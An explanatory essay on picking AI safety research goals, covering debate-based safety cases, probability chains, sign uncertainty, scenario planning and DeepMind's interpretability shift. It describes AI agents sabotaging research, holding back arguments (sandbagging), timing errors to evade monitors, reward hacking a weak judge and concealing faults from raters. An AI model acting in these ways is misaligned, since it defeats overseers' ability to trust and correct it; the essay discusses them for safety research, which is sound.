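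The company has to support the claim about correct answers indirectly, because it wouldn't need debate if it could check the answers itself. Buhl and colleagues imagine a procedure, requiring an enormous amount of work, that follows every argument and counterargument to the end and has a judge rule on each. They then need to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure, and that the procedure's answers are mostly true.

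Debate may not match the procedure because of obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find in a realistic amount of computing time, even if both know it exists. A dishonest debater could use them to avoid losing. The procedure could also go wrong if the judges share a bias, or if some truths can't be reached by step-by-step argument. For example, an experienced researcher may correctly predict that a project will fail but be unable to say why.

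In the notation Buhl and colleagues use, doubts like these are called defeaters, which are claims that would undermine the evidence if true. They are natural candidates for the finding that ends a project. If most of the questions that AI companies ask turned out to depend on hunches, better rules for debate would do little for this safety case.

Whether a few mistakes can do serious harm depends on how they are distributed across runs. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, one action in 1,000 is bad on average, and sabotage takes ten bad actions in the same run. If the errors fell at random, about one run in nine million would contain enough of them for sabotage. But an agent that could choose when to err might make no errors in nine runs and ten in the next, with the same average. UK AISI notes that learning theory normally treats failures as random, while a sufficiently advanced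 model might control them. The company would therefore need a limit on the errors in each run, as well as on the average.

The AISI team also used a black-box assumption, identifying "eliciting bad contexts", or finding the situations in which a model would misbehave, as a separate problem. People who study the inside of models can try to solve it without understanding the whole model, while people who design debates can continue their work by assuming a solution.

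### How the weakest link moves

AISI planned to pay specialists who weren't yet working on alignment, such as theoretical computer scientists, to work on problems like these. Its Alignment Project now funds this kind of work. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), the project had over £27 million available and made its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. Many of the project's alignment questions concern debate and related methods, but AISI attributes this largely to what its own teams and collaborators had worked on, and warns against reading it as a ranking of importance.

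The rules of debate have improved a lot since the sketch. Buhl and colleagues relied on a protocol that was then unpublished and appeared a month later in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). In it, one debater splits a claim into smaller ones, and the other gives each a probability. This reduces the problem of obfuscated arguments, but the protocol is only useful for questions where small changes in the probabilities don't change the answer.

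*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of questions, with stronger guarantees. Suppose a claim is true if most of the 99 published papers on a subject support it, and a debater, Alice, says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it, so her opponent, Bob, has about a one in four chance of exposing her by checking one at random. If she says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single one that doesn't would overturn the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The new protocol lets Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is this fragile.

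With a one in four chance at each of three stages, Bob catches Alice in about one debate out of 64. He may need a few hundred debates to be nearly sure of catching her, but following every branch would mean checking 99³ end points, or almost a million.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on these questions if it uses human judges only for their verdicts. Someone looking for a much faster protocol of that kind can therefore stop, and could study how people reach their judgements or move to another link. A researcher writing down what would end a project could include a result like this. UK AISI asks for impossibility results alongside guarantees on its *Computational Complexity Theory* page.

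The evidence on judges is less encouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 non-experts. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of an AI model, and chose again. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single AI adviser didn't help. About half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic, so this is a real improvement. But random guessing would get 50%, and the sketch needs judges who reliably reward the right answer.

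Weighted voting among several judges did better, at 65.3%. One AI judge improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while another seemed to get worse. These results matter because the sketch has an AI system imitate human judges during training, so the company has to worry about both how well people judge and how well the AI imitates them.

Google DeepMind has tried training with debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a debate, the model learned to convince the judge that wrong answers were correct, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic to argue against each solution kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

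In early experiments, however, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques. A word limit fixed this but left the critic less room for explanation. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

The limiting factor now looks more like the judges than the protocol. None of these results provides the missing evidence about exploration hacking either. But a model that has explored every way to please a bad judge is not necessarily safer, so that evidence is much more useful when the rewards are trustworthy, as Buhl and colleagues note.

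A developer that trains its research agents through debate would eventually use the results, and would need them before it relied on agents whose work its staff could no longer check. Google DeepMind's experiment shows that at least one developer is interested enough to test the idea, though it is still far from depending on it.

### Starting from a method

One commenter on AISI's agenda didn't expect debate to work, but thought the resulting sub-problems would be useful anyway. The same exercise could have started from what would make learning from human feedback work. The sketch works back from the claim that "debate makes this agent safe", so someone who doubts debate has little reason to accept everything below that claim.

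A member of the AISI team agreed that it was important that some of the ideas not depend on debate. The exercise had also made exploration hacking look like a larger part of the alignment problem than it had before. A researcher who isn't sure about debate can choose a problem like exploration hacking, which would also come up in other chains.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more broadly that alignment researchers have tended to present a safety case as a justification once the system is built, whereas engineers in established safety-critical industries use one to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch partly avoids this objection because it came before the system and relies on training that continues during use. But it covers only one danger in detail, research sabotage, and leaves malicious code and the agent's escape for similar arguments. The argument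 also isn't strong with current techniques, by the sketch's own account. For now, the sketch is more useful for finding research problems than for showing that a system is safe.

### Multiplying along the chain

Rough probabilities can help to find the limiting factor. Suppose a team thinks its research has a 0.3 chance of succeeding. If it succeeds, there is a 0.2 chance that developers adopt it in time. If they do, there is a 0.1 chance that it decides the outcome, meaning that things go well when they would otherwise have gone badly. Writing *S*, *A* and *D* for success, adoption and deciding the outcome, and reading the bar as "given",

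*P(S, A and D) = P(S) × P(A | S) × P(D | S and A) = 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.006*.

If the team could raise the chance of adoption to 0.5, perhaps by working with a developer from the start, the result would be 0.015, or 2.5 times as high. Raising the chance that the research succeeds to 0.4 would give only 0.008, or 1.33 times as high. The team should probably spend some of its research time on adoption, even though researchers may prefer to improve the research because that is what they are good at.

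To find the limiting factor, the team has to compare how much it could change each number with the same effort. The limiting factor isn't always the smallest number. Doubling the 0.1 would double the result, but the team may have no way to do that, because the 0.1 depends on how dangerous AI turns out to be and on what everyone else does.

Each factor has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. Developers may adopt only 5% of all the safety methods that researchers propose, because most of them don't work. A team that used this figure instead of the 20% adoption rate for methods that work would count the chance that the method fails twice, and its estimate would be a quarter of what it should be.

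Some mistakes are harder to notice. Suppose that AI progress is equally likely to be slow or fast. If it is slow, the research has a 0.5 chance of succeeding, and developers would then adopt it with a chance of 0.36. If it is fast, the chances are 0.1 and 0.04. The averages are 0.3 and 0.2, as before, so it seems natural to multiply them and get 0.06 for success and adoption together. The correct figure is

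*½ × 0.5 × 0.36 + ½ × 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.092*,

which is about half as much again. The research mostly succeeds when progress is slow, and that is also when developers have time to adopt it. The team should therefore have asked how likely adoption is in the cases where the research succeeds, which comes to about 0.31.

Even with the right factors, the numbers are usually guesses, and multiplying them compounds their errors. If each of the three original numbers could be three times too high or too low, the answer could lie anywhere between about 0.0002 and 0.16. A difference between one project at 0.006 and another at 0.004 is therefore too small to justify a career choice. People can also lower the answer by splitting the chain into more steps and doubting each one modestly, or raise it by leaving steps out. The calculation also covers only one way the research could help, and none of the ways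 it could do harm.

Comparisons within a chain are safer. Raising the probability of adoption from 0.2 to 0.5 multiplies the result by 2.5 whatever the other two numbers are, provided the change doesn't affect them. The comparison still depends on the guess about adoption, but a team can improve that guess by asking developers what they would need before using the method. Li and colleagues warn against arguments that depend heavily on individual pieces of evidence when each rests on fuzzy human judgement, and a long product of invented probabilities is a good example.

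### Who does what

BlueDot says a plan should answer "who does what, when, how and why?" The "why" covers both how an action serves the wider goal and why the people responsible would want to take it. Many plans for AI safety fail on the second part because they need companies or governments to act against their own interests.

BlueDot also has two checklists for plans, which should be sufficient, action-orientated, feasible and encompassing (SAFE), and ideally also clear, robust, informed, specific and positive (CRISP). These criteria are for the whole field, and no single project could meet all of them. "Sufficient", for example, means the world would be in a good state if everyone carried out the plan. But a project can still be feasible, specific and informed, which includes being able to tell early whether it is working.

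Here is a weak project statement:

> We will advance interpretability research so that future AI systems are safer and more trustworthy.

It names who will do the research but not who will use it. "Advance" could mean almost anything, there is no date or method, and the reason only repeats the goal. Almost any paper on interpretability would count as success, and no result would give the team a reason to stop.

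A stronger statement might be:

> By June 2027, three of us will train twenty models to debate, including ten that we train to hold back their best arguments. We will then freeze each model, train its opponent further, and see whether the change in reward shows which models held back. If it does, the oversight team at a company testing debate training will use the method before deciding that autumn whether to train its research agents through debate. If we can't tell the two groups apart, we will drop the method.

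This statement answers all five questions. The company has its own reason to take part, since an agent that fakes results would waste its money as well as endanger other people. The statement is also specific enough that a critic could object that twenty models are too few, or that the company will have decided by the summer.

The plan's main weakness is that a model trained to hold back may not behave like one that has learned to do so by itself. A method that misses the planted cases is unlikely to catch the natural ones, so the company would have good reason to drop that method. Catching the planted cases would be weaker evidence that a method works, and the company would be unwise to rely on this test alone.

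## Choosing between goals whose effects are uncertain

A campaigner may have an excellent plan for getting a strict AI law passed but little idea whether the law would make a catastrophe more or less likely. This uncertainty about whether success would help or harm, called sign uncertainty, should affect the choice of a goal even more than doubt about whether the plan will work.

### The cost of possible harm

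Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) shows with a simple example why sign uncertainty is so costly. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. Its expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, is

*0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40*,

so each unit costs $25,000. Now suppose that the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, which leaves a 40% chance that it does nothing. The expected value falls to

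*0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 20*,

and each unit costs $50,000. The grant is still twice as likely to do a lot of good as a lot of harm, but it has lost half its value.

If the chance of harm is *q*, the expected value is 40 − 100*q*, which reaches zero when *q* is 40%. More generally, a grant with a chance *p* of doing an amount of good *G* and a chance *q* of doing an amount of harm *H* breaks even when

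*pG = qH*.

If the possible harm were 200 units instead of 100, the grant would break even at a 20% chance of harm. A funder with other uses for its money should set its limit well below the break-even point. If it could buy 30 units elsewhere for the same $1 million, it should reject this grant once the chance of harm passes 10%.

Open Philanthropy deliberately made risky grants, hoping that a few big successes would make up for many failures. A funder like this can tolerate a lot of grants that achieve nothing, but far fewer that do damage.

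The foundation had encountered sign uncertainty more often in AI governance than in its technical alignment grants. Tighter regulation in the US and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might make politics more cooperative by speeding up economic growth, but it would also leave less time to prepare.

Sometimes it is possible to turn this kind of doubt into a narrower question. Suppose a law halves the danger from every AI project that stays in the country, while any project that moves abroad to escape the law becomes three times as dangerous. If a fifth of the projects leave, the total danger is

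*0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1*

times what it was before, so the law has achieved nothing. It does good if fewer projects leave and harm if more do. "Would regulation help?" is very hard to research, but people can at least look for evidence on how often companies move to avoid regulation.

The foundation funded research on which goals would help. It also funded scholarships and career advice, which build up a field without committing it to a single goal.

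### Solving the problems that leaders can see

It may be less certain than it seems that technical research does more good than harm. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Wei Dai, 2025) sorts safety problems by whether decision-makers recognize and understand them. Company leaders and policymakers understand a legible problem well enough that they probably won't release an AI system, or allow its release, while the problem appears unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or commonly overlooked, so they may release the system or allow its release without solving the problem. Dai acknowledges that legibility is a matter of degree.

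An AI system that helps terrorists build biological weapons is a legible problem. *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a follow-up by Dai, lists problems he thinks are harder to see. One is that AI systems may have to be competent at philosophy before people can rely on their help with safety research. Another is that an unusual ability to coordinate could concentrate resources and power after human-level AI arrives.

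Suppose a company will release a powerful system as soon as it has solved one visible problem, and researchers elsewhere need eighteen months to solve a hidden one. If the company takes two years to solve the visible problem, the researchers will solve the hidden one before the release. But if extra researchers help the company finish in one year, it will release the system six months before anyone has solved the hidden problem.

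Dai concludes that working on highly legible problems may do little to reduce existential risk, or may even increase it. Making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution. Work on a problem can also go from helpful to harmful once leaders notice it, if other problems are still hidden. A team that has drawn attention to its problem should therefore consider moving on, even though its staff and funding will tend to keep it where it is.

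The argument depends on leaders delaying a release until problems are solved, and several commenters doubted that they would. One pointed out that the Pentagon had announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after a scandal in which xAI's chatbot called itself "MechaHitler". Dai replied that the argument could be limited to problems that are likely to delay a release. That is reasonable, but it narrows the conclusion a lot. If nobody would delay a release over a problem, solving it makes the released system safer without bringing the release forward.

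The break-even calculation works here too. Let *g* be the chance that leaders would wait until someone had solved the problem. If they would wait, extra work mainly makes the release earlier, which does an amount of harm *H* because people have less time for hidden problems. If they wouldn't, the work does an amount of good *B*. Its expected value is

*(1 − g)B − gH*,

which is positive as long as *g* is below *B/(B + H)*. When the good and the harm are equally large, the work is worth doing if leaders are more likely to go ahead than to wait. If the harm is only a quarter as large as the good, the work is worth doing unless the chance that they would wait is above 80%.

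Dai made this argument because he was uneasy that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. A commenter thought the argument failed in this case because Anthropic was very unlikely to delay a model over a mediocre "model spec", the document that describes how the model should behave. The commenter expected that without Carlsmith's work the spec would be worse, but dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.

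The same commenter noted that problems tend to get easier to work on as they become more visible, because researchers can then study them in experiments. Dai had compared equally tractable problems, but real ones often differ in tractability. If visible problems are easier to work on, the best time for safety work may be just before AI becomes dangerous, when many of the problems will be obvious. However, more people will probably be working on the obvious problems by then, so each extra person may add less.

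Working on visible problems can also prepare researchers to work on hidden ones. Dai attributes this argument to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and illustrates it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The method helps align current models, and developing it may have given researchers skills they will need for systems whose work people can't easily judge. Dai responds by asking whether there are even less visible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

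Another commenter used the same training method as an example of a different danger, that progress on visible problems can make hidden ones worse. For instance, a model could learn to conceal faults that people would mark down. But this commenter was suspicious of Dai's argument, which implies that people should avoid doing something good because others will react badly.

Some readers found the idea familiar. One mentioned a 2023 talk in which Shlegeris imagined a company that was about to deploy transformative AI and was handling alignment as sensibly as it could, then asked what research he could do now to improve its plan. The reader took this to mean working on problems that companies neglect today but will care about by the time they deploy such AI. If that is right, much of the disagreement is about which problems leaders will notice without help. Researchers who expect leaders to notice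 most problems as AI improves should do the research early so that the results are ready in time, while those who expect leaders to miss the most important problems should put more effort into explaining them.

Dai's argument seems more useful as a question to ask about a project than as a general rule. For example, a team that wants to catch models holding back in debates can ask whether any company would delay a release over that problem. If none would, solving it is unlikely to speed up a release. The team also shouldn't treat a problem's obscurity as evidence of its importance, since people may be neglecting it because it doesn't matter much.

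### Varying the scenario

Whether a goal does good often depends on strategic parameters that nobody can forecast well. Convergence Analysis describes a large survey in which AI experts disagreed widely and their answers changed with the phrasing of the questions. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, users of the forecasting site Metaculus did only slightly better than chance. In another tournament, AI specialists and people with excellent forecasting records spent months trying to persuade each other about the risk of extinction from AI, but their estimates didn't converge.

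Scenario planning is a way to compare options without relying on a single forecast. The planner chooses a few parameters that matter to the decision, gives each one several possible values, and combines the values into a set of scenarios. The planner then judges every option in every scenario and looks for options that do well in most of them. If the choice between two good options depends on which scenario comes true, it is worth forecasting which one will.

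Convergence Analysis gives a simple case with two parameters. The economist Anton Korinek considered three possibilities: artificial general intelligence arrives in about five years, it arrives in about twenty, or business continues as usual. Anthropic considered three levels of difficulty for making AI safe. Combining the two sets gives nine scenarios.

Planners need to consider timing and the difficulty of alignment together. If artificial general intelligence arrives in twenty years rather than five, there is more time to prepare, but if making it safe turns out to be easy, five years might be better because people would get the benefits sooner. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* uses both factors to compare three major plans.

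The number of combinations grows very quickly as parameters are added, and Convergence Analysis puts the limit for ordinary reasoning at around four to six parameters. Hua and Belfield reached 486 scenarios when they studied how well European competition law would work as AI develops. They mostly judged the law against one parameter at a time, which made the task manageable but would miss most effects of combining parameters. Kilian and colleagues had fourteen parameters and more than 15 million scenarios. They surveyed experts and used a computer to pick four scenarios to represent clusters of the experts' forecasts. Four scenarios are much easier to use, but they depend on the kind of expert forecast that scenario planners have reason to distrust.

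Planners can usually limit the number of parameters by dropping any that don't affect which option is best. They should also separate what they can change from what they can't. For example, a small research group can't control whether international safety standards exist, but that may be what a diplomat should work on.

Planners can also make an option look robust by designing it around the scenarios they will test it on. CFG's *AI Preparedness* proposes twenty policies for Europe that CFG judged to perform well in all five of its AI scenarios. CFG had used the same scenarios to identify the policies, so it isn't surprising that they passed. They might still be good policies, but testing them on a scenario that somebody else wrote after they were chosen would provide stronger evidence.

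### Goals that suit different visions

Planners can also vary their assumptions about what a successful strategy looks like. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance* (Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) compares nine high-level views of how to get safely through the transition to powerful AI. The views differ in how involved governments are, how centralised AI development is, and how the major powers relate to each other.

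The comparison rates each vision red, yellow or green for feasibility and for its effect on three dangers: a takeover by misaligned AI, a war resulting from competition over AI, and a small group using AI to concentrate power. Delaney and colleagues call the ratings subjective, so they are probably more useful for finding a vision's weak points than for identifying the best one overall.

Better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable under almost all of the nine visions. A larger American lead over China in advanced AI is desirable under fewer of them. If the US is meant to build powerful AI first and then set the rules, a larger lead gives it more time to be careful. But the lead looks less valuable in visions that try to keep the peace by preserving an international balance of power, because it might frighten other countries into doing something desperate.

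Someone who wants to work on cybersecurity can therefore start without choosing a vision, but someone who wants to increase the American lead should first think about the questions that divide the visions. Delaney and colleagues call these questions cruxes. They include how fast AI will progress and how much it will change relations between countries.

A goal that nearly every vision supports may still not be the best one to work on, because it might do only a little good, or one more person might add little to it. AI companies, for instance, already have commercial reasons to protect their models from theft, so an extra dollar for cybersecurity may sometimes replace money they would have spent anyway.

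### What experts can agree on

Open Philanthropy also commissioned the think tank Rethink Priorities to survey experts. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* covered 53 possible intermediate goals. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities sent the survey to 229 people it believed were knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 replied.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because it ended around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI policy has changed a great deal since. The respondents were also a selected group, and fewer than half of the people contacted took part. Rethink Priorities put the results in a shared folder instead of publishing them normally, and readers at first had to request access. The think tank later opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because its view of the risks and benefits had changed, but kept its policy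 on sharing the information. This caution may have been sensible, but it makes the findings harder to debate in public and build on.

A later survey, *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 practices that companies developing artificial general intelligence might adopt. On average, the 51 who replied agreed with all 50. About 98% supported measures such as assessing risks before deployment, testing for dangerous capabilities and letting outsiders audit the models.

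This can be reconciled with the disagreement Muehlhauser found among veterans of the field, because the respondents could support every measure without giving anything up, while a funder has to choose. Someone who wants to ban advanced AI and someone who wants a careful company to build it first can both support outside audits, but they would still disagree about whether it was good for the careful company to move faster.

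Averages can also hide uncertainty about whether a goal would do good or harm. If ten experts think a goal would do five units of good and ten think it would do five units of harm, the average is zero, just as it would be if all twenty thought the goal was pointless. A funder should react differently to the two cases, since only the first suggests that the goal could be important. A more useful survey would ask the experts to divide a fixed budget between the goals, and would show how many of them consider each goal harmful.

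### Three ways to choose

Even people who agree about the likely effects of their options can disagree about which to pick. Suppose a small foundation can afford only one of three projects, and it thinks AI progress has a 50% chance of being slow, a 30% chance of being steady and a 20% chance of being fast. The numbers in the table are invented units of benefit.

| Project | Slow (50%) | Steady (30%) | Fast (20%) | Expected value |
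|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push for a strict national AI law | 30 | 30 | −40 | 16 |
| Improve cybersecurity at AI companies | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Campaign for an emergency halt | −20 | −10 | 100 | 7 |

The law helps if other countries have time to copy it, but if progress is fast, it holds back careful companies at the worst moment. The campaign could be decisive in that case, but otherwise it looks like a false alarm and makes policymakers less willing to listen later.

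A foundation that maximises expected value will choose the law. That rule suits someone who trusts the numbers and makes many independent grants, since the good and bad results should roughly average out. But a small change in the probabilities can change the answer. If fast progress has a 30% chance instead of 20%, and the other two scenarios stay in the same proportion to each other, the law's expected value is only 9 and the campaign's is about 19. It would be hard to show that 20% is right and 30% is wrong, because the forecasts are so poor.

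A foundation that cares about robustness will probably choose cybersecurity, which does some good in every scenario. This choice is attractive when people can't agree on the probabilities or when mistakes would be hard to undo, but the foundation gives up a lot of possible benefit.

Which project is most "robust" also depends on what the word means. Cybersecurity has the best worst case. But the foundation could instead try to minimize its largest possible regret, where regret is how far a project falls short of the best one in the same scenario. Cybersecurity falls short by 90 if progress is fast, while the campaign never falls short by more than 50. The foundation would then choose the campaign, even though the campaign does harm in two of the three scenarios.

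The third approach is to concentrate on the scenario where one's work matters most. The foundation multiplies each benefit in the table by the probability of its scenario. The largest result is 100 × 0.2 = 20, for the campaign in the fast scenario, compared with 30 × 0.5 = 15 for the law in the slow one. So the foundation plans for fast progress and chooses the campaign.

Focusing on one scenario can make sense because the same effort often does more in some scenarios than in others. For example, work that multiplies the odds of a good outcome by 1.5 raises a 50% chance to 60%, but a 1% chance to only about 1.5% and a 99% chance to about 99.3%. People may therefore do the most good by preparing for scenarios where success is neither hopeless nor nearly certain. This focus also helps a small team become good at something specific.

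But in this example, the rule ignores what the campaign does when progress isn't fast. There is an 80% chance of that, and the campaign would then do about 16 units of harm on average. Concentrating on one scenario is much safer when a project has no effect in the others. If the campaign did no harm outside the fast scenario, its expected value would be 20, which is higher than the law's.

A larger funder could split its money equally between the law and the campaign. If each then had half its usual effect, the results would be 5, 10 and 30. The expected value would be 11.5, slightly more than for cybersecurity, and the combination would do some good in every scenario. This assumes that neither project makes the other less effective, which is doubtful here because politicians who had just passed a strict law might feel they had already dealt with the problem.

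Which of the three rules is best depends on the situation. Maximizing expected value seems right when the probabilities are fairly well established and the possible harms are small. If people disagree about the probabilities and a mistake could be permanent, avoiding serious harm should count for more. A specialist team can reasonably concentrate on one scenario when others are covering the rest and its work would do little damage if that scenario didn't happen.

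### Assuming a convenient world

Concentrating on one scenario can turn into wishful thinking, in which people stop planning for the world they believe they live in. In April 2022, Yudkowsky, who thought humanity's chances of surviving advanced AI were extremely poor, warned against assuming a plan will work on the grounds that everyone is doomed if it doesn't.

He thought people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. Each time they meet another unpleasant possibility, they can say that they would be doomed if it were true and so may as well assume it is false. Suppose a team assumes that progress will be slow, that governments will cooperate, that its method will work on much more capable models, that every major company will adopt it, and that nobody will steal the models. If each assumption independently has a 30% chance of being true, there is only about a one in 400 chance that all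 five are true, yet the team's members may feel that they have made only a few reasonable simplifications.

Yudkowsky also thought that desperate plans often do harm. The people who invent them tend to dismiss objections by saying that nothing else could succeed, and the plans take resources away from work that fits the world as it is. He preferred to keep improving the chances in the world that seemed most likely, so that people would be ready to use any unexpected good news.

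In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), Jeffrey Ladish largely agreed with the strategy but found Yudkowsky's description of it demotivating. He borrowed an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly asks which future cards could still win the game and plays as though one of them will come, because minimising losses is no use if it only delays defeat.

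Ladish didn't think this justified convenient assumptions. A successful plan for AI will probably need several things to go right, and it seems fair to work on one of them even if the others are unlikely to go right in time. This is different from assuming something because it makes one's favourite plan work.

One way to judge a goal is to ask whether other plans would also need it. Many routes to a good outcome require some way of noticing when an AI system is deceiving people, so a researcher can work on that without betting on a single route. Far fewer require one particular company to build transformative AI first. If someone's plan fails unless their own employer wins the race, they should suspect that convenience has influenced their reasoning.

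Commenters pointed out that a card player can often work out every way to win, but nobody can do this for AI. A group that believes it has found the only remaining chance may take a serious risk and destroy other chances it hadn't noticed. For example, people who think buying time is the only hope might support a reckless way of delaying AI that makes later cooperation impossible. One commenter added that it is much easier to come up with a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so a few people who make this mistake could do more harm than many others do good.

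Before relying on an unlikely scenario, a team should therefore write down its assumptions, how likely they are to all be true, and what effect the project would have if any were false. The foundation considering an emergency campaign would have to admit that it was betting on a 20% chance. It could then look for a version that did less harm in the other 80% of cases, such as drafting the plans for a halt now and campaigning for them only if progress speeds up.

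## How a Google DeepMind team changed its interpretability research

For much of 2024, a team at Google DeepMind worked on a tool for breaking AI models into parts to see how they work. By the end of 2025, the team had made the tool a low priority, stopped trying to understand whole models, and started choosing problems by asking what would help artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, and his colleagues explained the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Such accounts are rare (as one reader remarked, "Most people pivot quietly"), and this one shows how a group restated the purpose of its work and what it then did differently.

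### Taking a network apart

A neural network turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a huge number of small calculations. The numbers in these calculations include weights, which stay fixed after training, and activations, which the network computes for each input. Its developers can look up every number, but the numbers have no labels, so interpretability researchers try to find out what they mean.

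Some activations are fairly easy to interpret. For example, image-recognition networks contain units that respond to curves, cars or floppy ears, according to the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers call such properties features, and they call a set of connected features a circuit.

The field's most ambitious goal is to reverse engineer a network completely. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes this as specifying everything the network computes, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode, an informal outline of a computer program. People could then look for deception in the program itself instead of guessing from the model's behavior.

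One obstacle is superposition. A network seems to represent many more concepts than it has units, so each unit helps represent several unrelated concepts and is hard to interpret alone. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) treated this as the problem to solve first because so many later hopes depended on solving it.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to untangle the concepts. It rewrites a list of activations, *x*, as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

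*x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ*.

Each *d* is a direction, and each *z* is the amount of that direction present. The dictionary may have a million entries, but nearly all the *z*s are zero for any one input. Researchers hope each entry will stand for a single concept, and some seem to, such as one that responds to mentions of living rooms. Researchers usually scored an autoencoder by how closely the sum matched *x* for a given number of non-zero *z*s.

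According to *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (Nanda, 2024), the team's two main goals in April 2024 were to build sparse autoencoders for larger models and to study the basic science of these autoencoders.

### Nineteen reasons and a critic

Most safety researchers wanted to understand networks because they thought it would make AI safer, but they had many ideas about how. Nanda (2022), in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, collected 19 of these ideas in a few hours while he was at Anthropic. Understanding models might speed up other alignment research, let a developer check a model for deception before releasing it, help rival companies trust each other, or give regulators something to require. One entry was the question of whether anybody needed a theory of impact, since it was hard to imagine a world where understanding these systems didn't help.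 A small discussion group rated the benefit to other alignment research highest and checking for deception second.

A list like this gives people reasons to enter the field but doesn't help them much to choose a project. Proving that a model isn't deceptive would take nearly complete understanding, while catching some deceptive models might take far less. Nanda later wrote that it was better to keep many theories in mind than to work back carefully from one "specific and fragile" theory.

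In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie rejected most of the list. He thought that whatever people wanted to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. He expected that if DeepMind announced it had found deception in a language model, ordinary prompting would have contributed more to the finding than interpretability.

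Segerie also couldn't see what the finished work would look like. He doubted the plan to list every feature in a model and look for dangerous ones, because a feature that responds to guns may only mean that the model can recognise a gun, and dangerous abilities such as hacking depend on many features that are harmless alone. He was just as doubtful about complete reverse engineering. Researchers had worked out part of how a small model chooses between "Mary" and "John" at the end of a sentence, and he thought it would take a three-hour video to understand their diagram and method.

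Segerie also worried that interpretability could do harm by speeding up AI progress. His example was induction heads, which are parts of a language model that help it continue a repeated pattern. Understanding them had helped people design better models. A Stanford essay, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, cites the same discovery as evidence that interpretability is useful. Both accounts can be factually right, but whether the discovery counts in the field's favour depends on whether faster progress is good.

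One reader replied that Segerie had listed alternatives to interpretability without showing that they were better. Nanda mostly sided with the essay's critics, and eight months after it was published his team was still concentrating on sparse autoencoders. But people could at least test whether simpler methods worked just as well.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

The simplest rival is a linear probe. Researchers collect activations from examples that they have labelled "yes" or "no", and find a list of weights *w* and a number *b* such that

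*w · x + b*

is positive for the "yes" examples and negative for the others. This is quick to do and cheap to run.

The team expected sparse autoencoders to help probes cope with unfamiliar cases. A linear probe can use every activation, so it may pick up accidental patterns in the examples. A probe limited to a few entries in the autoencoder's dictionary should have to rely on the relevant concepts.

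Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who were on the team, tested this in 2025 by trying to detect when a user wants something harmful from a model. They trained probes on 4,046 examples. Some were harmful requests inside jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in an alarming text. The main test used 3,850 examples from different sources, with jailbreaks and harmful-looking but harmless requests of kinds that weren't in the training data.

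The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A single dictionary entry couldn't fit the training examples. About 20 entries could, and did well on new examples of the same kind, but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost relevant information.

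Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader test with 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline appeared on a front page. Nanda and Rajamanoharan were co-authors, so the two tests aren't fully independent. The researchers picked whichever of five standard methods did best on a set of practice examples, then tested it on fresh ones. They repeated this with autoencoder probes added to the choices and checked whether the final results improved. Because they picked the method using only the practice examples, they couldn't try many autoencoders on the fresh ones and report the luckiest.

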